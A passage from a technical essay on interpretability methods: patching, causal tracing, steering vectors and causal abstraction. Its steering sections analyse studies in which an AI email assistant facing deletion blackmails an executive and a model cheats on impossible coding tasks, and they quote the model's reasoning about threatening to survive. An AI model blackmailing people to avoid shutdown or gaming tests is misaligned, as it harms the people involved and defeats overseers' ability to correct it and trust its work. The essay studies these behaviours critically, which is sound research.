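| Name movers (3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text. On clean sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on average. Replacing the word makes them attend to the other name in the same way, while noise splits their attention between the two (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' signal recovers the full logit difference after a replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one duplicate-token head that normally helps with the task appear to hinder it. The researchers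 call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss components that work against an output. After a replacement, the original answer has an average probability of 3%, so a patch can lower it by at most three percentage points on average. Patching one negative name mover lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the detection threshold. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability before patching was 0.05% and neither negative name mover was detectable, though both still were using logit difference.

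The logit difference can also make a damaging patch look like a partial recovery. If a patch damages the model so badly that it no longer favours either name, the difference in the example above rises from −3.5 to 0, which gives a normalised effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

The results also depend on which word is corrupted. None of the four combinations in the table found more than one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the two names in the first clause, almost every method found all three. They suggest that different corruptions trace different information. A patching experiment may therefore miss a head that matters to the task.

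### What the two prompts have in common

A patch has no effect if the activation is the same in both runs, so patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them can show where the model processes the leader's identity, but not what makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one.

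Patching leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts have in common, which is partly an advantage for testing trigger claims. If both prompts in a coding pair state the same time limit, patching doesn't change the activation that represents it, so researchers won't mistake that activation for the trigger, as they might with ablation. But the trigger may still work only when the time limit is present. Testing this requires another pair of prompts in which only the time limit differs.

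One sentence from the indirect-object task can yield many prompt pairs. Exchanging the first two names ("Mary and John" for "John and Mary") changes the position of the answer but not the answer. Replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name removes the repetition that the published rule depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when looking for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. Testing a claim that an activation triggers cheating would similarly need pairs that separately vary the deadline, the number of failed tests and whether a shortcut is available. The researcher should choose the pairs before seeing which one gives the largest effect.

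### Known circuits on altered sentences

Fifteen templates are still a narrow sample of English, and Wang and colleagues found sentences that their rule doesn't cover. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length wasn't the cause. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. But a rule that discards repeated names would leave no name to output here, and the model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time.

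In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit by itself on similar sentences by replacing everything outside it with average activations.

| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
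| Correct name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages cut the paths by which the repeated "Mary" would normally reach the duplicate-token heads, so they responded only to "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. The claim that these heads take part in the task held up on the new sentences, but the claim that they follow the three-step rule did not.

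In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person or changing active sentences to passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task, in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For the indirect-object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. A circuit failed if it lost more performance than sampling noise could explain, so some failures may be small, but others were large. A circuit for recalling the first object in a list of boxes and their contents reproduced 93% of the model's performance on that question, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

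The same study shows why a good average score doesn't establish a single mechanism. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only the mixed dataset would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

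*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence instead of averaging. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording. One of GPT-2's name mover heads was active in both groups but received very different input signals in each. When the correct name came second, a language model described the signal as marking the "second item in a parallel pair". Such automatic descriptions are only suggestive, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on them. Patching this head's output could restore the answer in both groups without revealing that different upstream activations had triggered the head.

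### Dropping the prompts a model gets wrong

Franco and colleagues traced only sentences that the model completed correctly. This is common practice, and it makes sense for explaining success, since denoising needs a correct answer to restore. But if the claim is that an activation is sufficient for an output, counterexamples would be among the discarded prompts, where the activation may occur without the output. Sampling only rollouts in which the model cheats has the same flaw.

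How many prompts a filter for correct answers removes depends on how the answers are scored. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, presumably because the correct name had to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. A filter using that stricter standard would remove about a fifth of the prompts.

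*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) included sentences the model got wrong and checked whether circuits reproduced those errors. With everything outside the 26-head circuit replaced by averages, the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the remaining errors, the circuit gave the correct answer. It still scored 0.956 on the usual measure, which compares average logit differences, because errors make up less than 1% of the sentences and barely affect an average.

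Circuits may reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. This removed the gap for some multiple-choice science questions. One Llama circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for errors. On the indirect-object task, however, circuits still reproduced errors less often than correct answers with equally narrow margins.

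The researchers then added heads at 63 positions to the 26-head circuit and tested it on new sentences. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had therefore left out parts of the model that help determine its answer on these sentences. The original circuit explains why GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name, but not why it chooses the wrong one in a particular case.

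### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, an early and influential use of patching, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL stores the facts it uses to complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added Gaussian noise to the words naming the subject, then restored activations from the noise-free run, a method they called causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

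Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. To test this, they developed ROME, which changes the weights of one of these MLPs so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test set, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The tracing result depends partly on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of facts and found that the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced subject. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda did the same, the peaks were 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, while single layers showed only a weak peak. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper result, so they don't conclude that noise exaggerates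 effects in general.

If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that another model, GPT-J, completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

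ROME's average success score at layer 6 was 99%, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. But this can't fully explain why tracing predicts editing success so poorly, because the researchers got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrased prompts and on related facts that should have stayed the same. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the correct answer from a noised subject. Even in the last case, which most closely matches tracing, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

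Hase and colleagues reply that tracing tests where a model carries information about a fact during a normal run, while editing tests where a change would alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Similarly, setting the second number in the three-number model changes the output, even though that number doesn't affect the output in normal runs. On this view, the weak correlation doesn't refute the tracing results, and successful edits don't confirm them.

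Later work has found some overlap between the sites that causal tracing identifies and the sites where edits work best. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in flexible order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing again identified early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, but edits worked best in a range of layers that only partly overlapped with this site. They therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that, for facts about athletes, editing components that researchers had identified by hand damaged the model's other abilities less than editing the sites found by causal tracing. On a second set of facts, the choice of site made almost no difference to the model's score on a general knowledge test.

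## Steering: adding an activation

A researcher who patches activations can only use values that the model has produced on some other prompt. Steering removes this restriction. The researcher picks a direction and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token position, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the dose. Since v·h′ = v·h + α, the strength along v rises by α, whatever it was before. A negative α lowers it. Researchers often add the same vector at every token.

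The same α can be large relative to one model's activations and negligible relative to another's, so Sofroniew and colleagues report a relative strength s, where α equals s times the average length of the residual stream at that layer. At s = 0.05, the added vector is a twentieth as long as a typical activation.

Steering tests whether adding an activation can change the output. Even if it does, this doesn't show that the activation changes the output in normal runs, where it may never rise by the amount added.

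### Results for "desperate" and other emotions

The most detailed blackmail results come from one scenario, in which Alex, the email assistant, learns that the company will wipe it in seven minutes and that only Kyle Johnson can stop this. The table compares these results with those for the list-summing task.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list-summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
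| Towards "desperate" (+0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" (−0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" (+0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" (−0.05) | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength for "calm" increased over the same range. Most of the tasks followed this pattern, although their cheating rates without steering differed.

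The effects of other emotions were less straightforward. Blackmail was most common at an "angry" strength of about +0.025 and declined at higher strengths, as the model began to expose the affair instead. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Steering away from "nervous" made it more common, and the model wrote confidently, with few of the moral reservations it usually expressed even when it blackmailed Kyle.

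No simple theory of emotion predicts all of this. If unpleasant emotions drove blackmail, "sad" should have increased it. If agitation did, making the model less "nervous" should have reduced it. Perhaps nervousness restrains the model and sadness makes it passive, but these explanations came after the results, so Peiris's objection about changing the emotion from case to case applies to them.

### What the results say about the trigger claim

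The results strongly support the claim that "desperate" raises the probability of blackmail and cheating in these tests, at least at a strength of 0.05. They count against the claim that it is always sufficient, since 28% of the rollouts steered towards "desperate" contained no blackmail. Every steered rollout cheated on the list-summing task, which is consistent with "desperate" being sufficient for cheating on that task at that strength.

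Necessity has more support in the blackmail scenario, where steering away from "desperate" eliminated the behaviour. But on the coding tasks, the model still cheated in about 5% of rollouts when steered at −0.1. If steering kept the "desperate" activation low throughout these rollouts, they refute the causal version of necessity. The model also blackmailed confidently when it was made less "nervous", and those rollouts may be further counterexamples. A researcher could check by recording the "desperate" reading in them.

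None of these experiments tests mediation, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation's strength below its level on any ordinary prompt. A better amount to subtract would be the difference between its average strength on an impossible task and on a matched solvable one.

Steering may also work through the text the model writes. With "desperate" at +0.05, the model's private reasoning in one blackmail rollout included "I have to threaten Kyle. It's my only chance to survive." The model reads its own reasoning before it drafts the email, so the direction might affect only the reasoning, which then leads to the threat. A researcher could copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered run and sample the rest. If blackmail remained about as common, the reasoning text alone would be enough to produce the effect.

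In the coding example, steering towards "desperate" led the model to take a shortcut, with no visible sign of emotion in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that emotion representations can influence behaviour without showing in the text. The direction may instead change something else at this steering strength, such as how long the model keeps trying before it declares a task impossible.

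They did check that the vectors affect word choice as expected. When the model completed "He feels", steering with an emotion's vector made the matching word more likely. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model didn't describe events from the stories used to build the vectors. But the "He feels" test used a strength of 0.5, ten times the strength in the table above, and a direction may have different effects at different strengths.

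### Random, related and opposed directions

As with ablation, the usual control is to repeat the experiment with random directions, here scaled to the length of the steering vector. Sofroniew and colleagues describe no such control for blackmail or cheating in the main text or the appendix.

The closest comparison in the appendix is a test of "emotion deflection" vectors, built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. These vectors point in quite different directions from the story-based ones and had "modest or insignificant impacts on blackmail rates". Together with the results for "happy" and "sad", this makes it unlikely that just any emotion-related vector would raise the blackmail rate. Adding and subtracting the "desperate" vector had opposite effects, which is also evidence against general damage to the model as the explanation.

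Random directions are still worth testing, but they are a weak baseline. Adding a small multiple α of a unit vector v to an activation changes an output score by roughly α·(g·v), where g is the score's gradient with respect to that activation. The increase is largest when v points along g. In d dimensions, a random v typically has only about 1/√d of that effect, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. A direction could therefore have several times the effect of a random one and still be only loosely related to the output.

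Steering with related concepts is a harder test. The 171 emotion words include "stuck", "stubborn" and "obstinate". If steering with these raised cheating as much as steering with "desperate" does, the label "desperate" would be too specific, even if the effect were real.

Steering with an opposed concept also helps test the claim, and "calm" had the opposite effect to "desperate", as expected. But vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to point in partly opposite directions, and the "calm" vector directly makes the word "desperate" less likely. So steering away from "calm" may partly repeat the "desperate" experiment rather than confirm it independently.

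### Varying the dose

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) object that researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. They varied the strength and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in responses such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, adding more of the feature should not make disclaimers rarer. The researchers added it while the model answered eight questions about its identity, and collected 96 responses at each strength. The strengths below are fractions of the average length of the residual stream vector on their test prompts.

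| Strength | −0.63 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +0.32, the model often switched to a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Only 12 of the 96 responses were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so the change in voice is weak evidence that the feature has a second coherent effect.

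A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. When the researchers subtracted it at a strength of about 0.26, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of responses. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was about as varied as before. The label was therefore partly right, since subtracting the feature reduced disclaimers, but it didn't cover the larger effect on voice.

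This result comes from one feature tested on three prompts. A screen of 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switch, so it is unclear how common such mismatches are. The researchers attribute the screen's null result to Qwen's text having already broken down at the strengths that changed its voice.

### Checking that the text still makes sense

A behaviour can disappear under steering because the model no longer writes sensible text. At the highest strength, steering another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", produced word loops or nonsense in 88.9% of responses. Philosophical vocabulary almost vanished as a result, which looked like a reversal of the feature's effect.

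Automatic checks can miss subtler damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's standard check tested for very short responses and immediate repetition of words or characters. It flagged none of the responses steered with the disclaimer feature at +0.32, even though their vocabulary was less than half as varied as that of unsteered responses. A researcher should therefore use several measures and read a sample of the responses.

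A coherence check would not have caught the misleading fall in blackmail at high "angry" strength, because the model was still writing coherent emails.

Whether a direction beats a control can depend on which output is measured. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together, 7 of 72 responses had meaningless codes in place of recipe ingredients. Such codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 responses under random directions that changed the residual stream's length and angle by about as much. But the random directions did reduce the variety of the vocabulary by about a third.

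The researchers then suppressed five other sets of three features that were active on ordinary tasks. None of the 360 resulting responses contained the codes, but the failure rate on the standard check ranged from 8.3% to 54.2% across the sets, compared with 4.2% for the original three features. Suppressing the original features therefore caused an unusual kind of damage. Counting only failed responses would have made it seem less harmful than suppressing the other sets.

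### Unrelated questions and tasks

Steering can appear to produce a specific response when it shifts many responses at once. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in *Detecting the Disturbance*, when they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B can detect a concept injected into its activations. They added a concept's vector at the tokens of one sentence, asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO".

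Without an injection, "NO" scored 3.96 higher than "YES". If any shift towards "YES" counts as a detection, the model succeeded in 97.3% of trials with the strongest injection at the first layer. Injection narrowed this gap by 3.19 on average, so "NO" still scored higher.

The researchers then repeated the injections but asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The balance shifted towards "YES" by 3.22, slightly more than for the detection question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. The apparent detections therefore show only that the injection made "YES" more likely in general.

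A shift towards "YES" could not explain the model's success on two further tasks. The model identified which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. It identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers swapped the two strengths in each trial, so a preference for one position could not explain this result. The model succeeded at both tasks only when the injection was in early layers.

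Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection. The result shows that the model's answer depends on where the injection was and how strong it was, which may require less than "introspection" suggests. The failure of the yes-or-no test does not necessarily apply to larger models, since the earlier study that inspired the test reported controls of this kind in frontier models.

The blackmail experiment could have a similar problem. When the unsteered model doesn't blackmail Kyle, it often responds that no email needs a reply, so steering towards "desperate" might just make it more likely to act at all. To check this, a researcher could remove the affair from the scenario and count the emails the model sends with and without steering. If it sent many more with steering, part of the rise in blackmail might reflect a general tendency to act.

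Some of the unrelated tasks should closely resemble the one being studied. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods meant to make models refuse harmful requests that they had previously answered. For each request, the researchers wrote ten harmless variants, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. The steered models often refused these variants too, even when their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. For cheating, a similar test would use tasks that look impossible but have an honest solution.

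### Comparing the dose with ordinary runs

Sofroniew and colleagues' appendix gives the average reading for each of the 171 emotions in ordinary runs, taken just before the response over a set of neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. These readings can be roughly compared with the steering strengths because they are cosine similarities, which express the strength along a direction as a fraction of the activation's length, much as the steering strengths do.

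The averages range from −0.044 for "impatient" to +0.050 for "empathetic", with "desperate" at −0.013. Adding 0.05 would raise the average "desperate" reading to about 0.037, which is within that range. Adding 0.1 would raise it to about 0.087, above the highest average, and subtracting 0.05 would lower it to about −0.063, below the lowest.

This comparison may overstate how unusual the steered values are, because the reading on a tense coding task could be far above its average over these prompts. The published traces don't show whether this happens, because they are scaled relative to each transcript.

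The comparison understates the intervention in another respect, because it ignores how long the steering lasts. Ordinary readings rise and fall from phrase to phrase, whereas the researchers steered throughout the blackmail evaluation. Adding 0.05 turns a typical activation by only about three degrees, but repeating that addition over hundreds of tokens may have a larger effect than one strong spike. Adding the vector for only a few tokens, at the height and duration of a spike in an unsteered rollout, would match the trigger claim more closely.

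In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues steered much more strongly. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. They then added an emotion vector, at a strength of 0.5, on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. In unsteered runs, the "blissful" reading on the activities never exceeded 0.038.

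At such a strength, the model may misread the options. When the researchers prompted it to describe defrauding elderly people while adding "blissful" at 0.5, its response was about "making someone's day brighter" and didn't mention fraud. They acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the input. Some of the change in the ratings could therefore come from misreading.

The preference experiment is stronger than the blackmail test in one respect, because it links the effects of steering to activations in ordinary runs. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's recorded activation and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (r = 0.85). However, the 35 emotions are not independent tests, because much of the pattern follows from whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. The same comparison for blackmail would show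 whether the emotions that best predict it in unsteered rollouts also change it most when used for steering.

However, recorded activations poorly predicted which layers steering would work in. For "blissful" and "hostile", the correlation with preferences was similar across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

### Can any prompt produce a steered activation?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, given random initial weights, a steered activation will with probability one match no activation that the unsteered model could produce on any prompt.

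The proof compares two prompts, x and x′. Let θ be the model's weights, let h̃(x; θ, v) be the activation at some position in x with steering, and let h(x′; θ) be the activation at some position in x′ without it. Define

g(θ, v) = ‖h(x′; θ) − h̃(x; θ, v)‖²

This distance, g, is zero only if the two activations match. It is a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. If v = 0, g is the distance between two unsteered activations, and earlier work showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. So g isn't zero everywhere, and a match has probability zero for any given pair of prompts. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that at least one of them matches is also zero.

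This version assumes that v is random. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to vectors computed by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. They also prove that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

The proof assumes that the MLP blocks use smooth functions of a suitable kind, that the initial weights come from an ordinary random distribution, and that training takes a finite number of steps. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. An activation made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 2^17 tokens, there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share an activation at a given position. The proof therefore doesn't settle the question for long prompts on real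 hardware.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small models, using vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When they chose the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave its ordinary response to it.

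The researchers then showed the model up to 64 examples of answers to harmful requests. With enough examples, the model answered such requests itself, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered activations. This suggests that examples and steering produce the same behaviour in different ways. However, a long prompt changes an activation in many ways, so the total distance between activations is a crude measure. Comparing the activations' strength along the refusal direction would be more informative.

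The theorem covers only exact matches. It applies equally to steering strengths of one billionth and 0.5, so it doesn't separate small changes to an activation from large ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come to a steered activation. Closeness matters more than an exact match for a trigger claim, because later layers will often respond in nearly the same way to nearly equal activations.

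An unreachable activation can also be informative. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to moving a muscle by external stimulation rather than through the body's natural motor control. Stimulating a nerve can still show which muscle it controls, even if the brain never sends exactly that signal. Mishra and colleagues accept that steering can show that an internal feature causally controls an output, but they warn against inferring that the model would carry out the same computation on an ordinary prompt.

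That inference becomes more reasonable when low steering strengths have an effect, the effect changes smoothly with strength, and prompts that raise the reading by a similar amount change the output in the same way. Cheating on the impossible tasks meets the first condition, since a strength of 0.05 was enough to affect it on the list-summing task. Testing the third would require new prompts that raise the "desperate" reading without making the task harder or a shortcut easier to find.

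## Interventions that succeed although the claim is false

Patching along a single direction copies a value from a real prompt but leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the resulting activation may be one that no prompt produces. Such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even though the direction has no effect on the output in ordinary runs.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

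In the three-number model, the activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and the output is the second number plus the third. Patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 gives

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two numbers equally. The strength along v is √2 on A and 0 on B, so patching from A into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0). This raises the output from 0 to 1, matching A's output, although the third number, which normally carries the difference, is still 0. Patching from B into A gives (1, −1, 1) and lowers the output to 0. The direction therefore passes both the denoising and noising tests.

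Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this result using a version of the model with different weights. For a patch to work, the value along the direction must differ between the two inputs and be able to influence the output. Here one number differs between the inputs but is disconnected from the output, while another could change the output but is dormant, meaning it stays the same on all the inputs. The patch turns the difference in the first number into a change in the second.

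Patching the first two numbers together exposes the problem. B's activation becomes (2, 0, 0) and the output stays at 0.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. Its last step maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions before that step have no effect on the MLP's output.

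The researchers used gradient descent to find the direction in this MLP that best transferred the position signal between sentences with the first two names swapped. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

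| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The MLP's output normally varied only weakly with the order of the names, but after patching along the direction, it varied strongly and in the opposite way. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

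The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so the result did not come from memorising particular sentences. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so training had not built this pathway into the MLP. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

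They also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one of these directions could make the model give another landmark's location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction that also relied on a disconnected part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact.

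### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations also vary naturally along disconnected dimensions, so even a direction the model uses may have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues use the third number in the toy model as an example. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, ½, ½) and (0, −½, ½), and (0, −½, ½) is disconnected because its entries cancel in the output. Using the original model's weights, they calculate that removing the disconnected part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the direction that carries the signal would fail the test.

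This loss occurs only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full effect, but it does the same for the misleading direction. The toy model has a single output number, so only one direction in its activations affects the output, and whatever remains of any other direction points along that one. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy model. It is more informative for an MLP with 768 output dimensions, especially alongside a patch of the whole MLP.

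Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large relative fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half. The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 small starts with a much larger preference. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it reduces the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. The patch therefore has a real effect, although it rarely changes the answer by itself.

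Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the direction may only have forced one particular answer.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the direction they found in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the one in the MLP. The groups disagree about the purpose of an explanation. A direction that works is useful for predicting and controlling what happens under intervention, whatever its usual role, but the MLP direction is the wrong explanation if the aim is to understand why the model answers as it does when nobody intervenes.

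A trigger claim can mean that forcing A raises the probability of O, or that A produces O in ordinary runs. Intervening on the misleading direction supports only the first claim. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel out. They consider this unlikely because the direction also appears with random weights, and because it would be surprising for strong signals to cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs.

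### Matching a network to an algorithm

A trigger claim is often part of a larger claim about the algorithm a model follows. Causal abstraction can test these larger claims. Under its definition, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network's activations have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, which Wu and colleagues helped develop, looks for the activations that correspond to each variable.

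First, the researcher proposes an algorithm. For the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the algorithm might record in a variable P whether the giver was named first or second, and then output the other name.

Next, the researcher chooses a layer and an invertible map φ, which rewrites the layer's activation h as a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for P. Usually φ is linear and amounts to a rotation.

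The researcher then runs the network on a base sentence and a source sentence, and replaces the base's numbers for P with those from the source:

h′ = φ⁻¹(numbers for P from the source, all other numbers from the base)

The network continues from h′. If the giver's name comes first in the source sentence, the algorithm's P changes from "second" to "first", so its answer for the base sentence changes from "Juana" to "Kristi". The network should now answer "Kristi" too.

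Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Gradient descent adjusts φ to raise this score on training pairs, and the researcher reports the score on other pairs. Makelov and colleagues searched for their directions in the same way, with P represented by a single number.

### Maps that can match anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under five assumptions:

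- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so that it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies its input, so φ can compute any variable of the algorithm from the activation. A swap usually creates a combination of numbers that no input produces. For each such combination, the proof defines φ⁻¹ to return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map in effect contains a table of the right answers. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. There are uncountably many activations to choose from and only countably many combinations,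 so φ can remain invertible.

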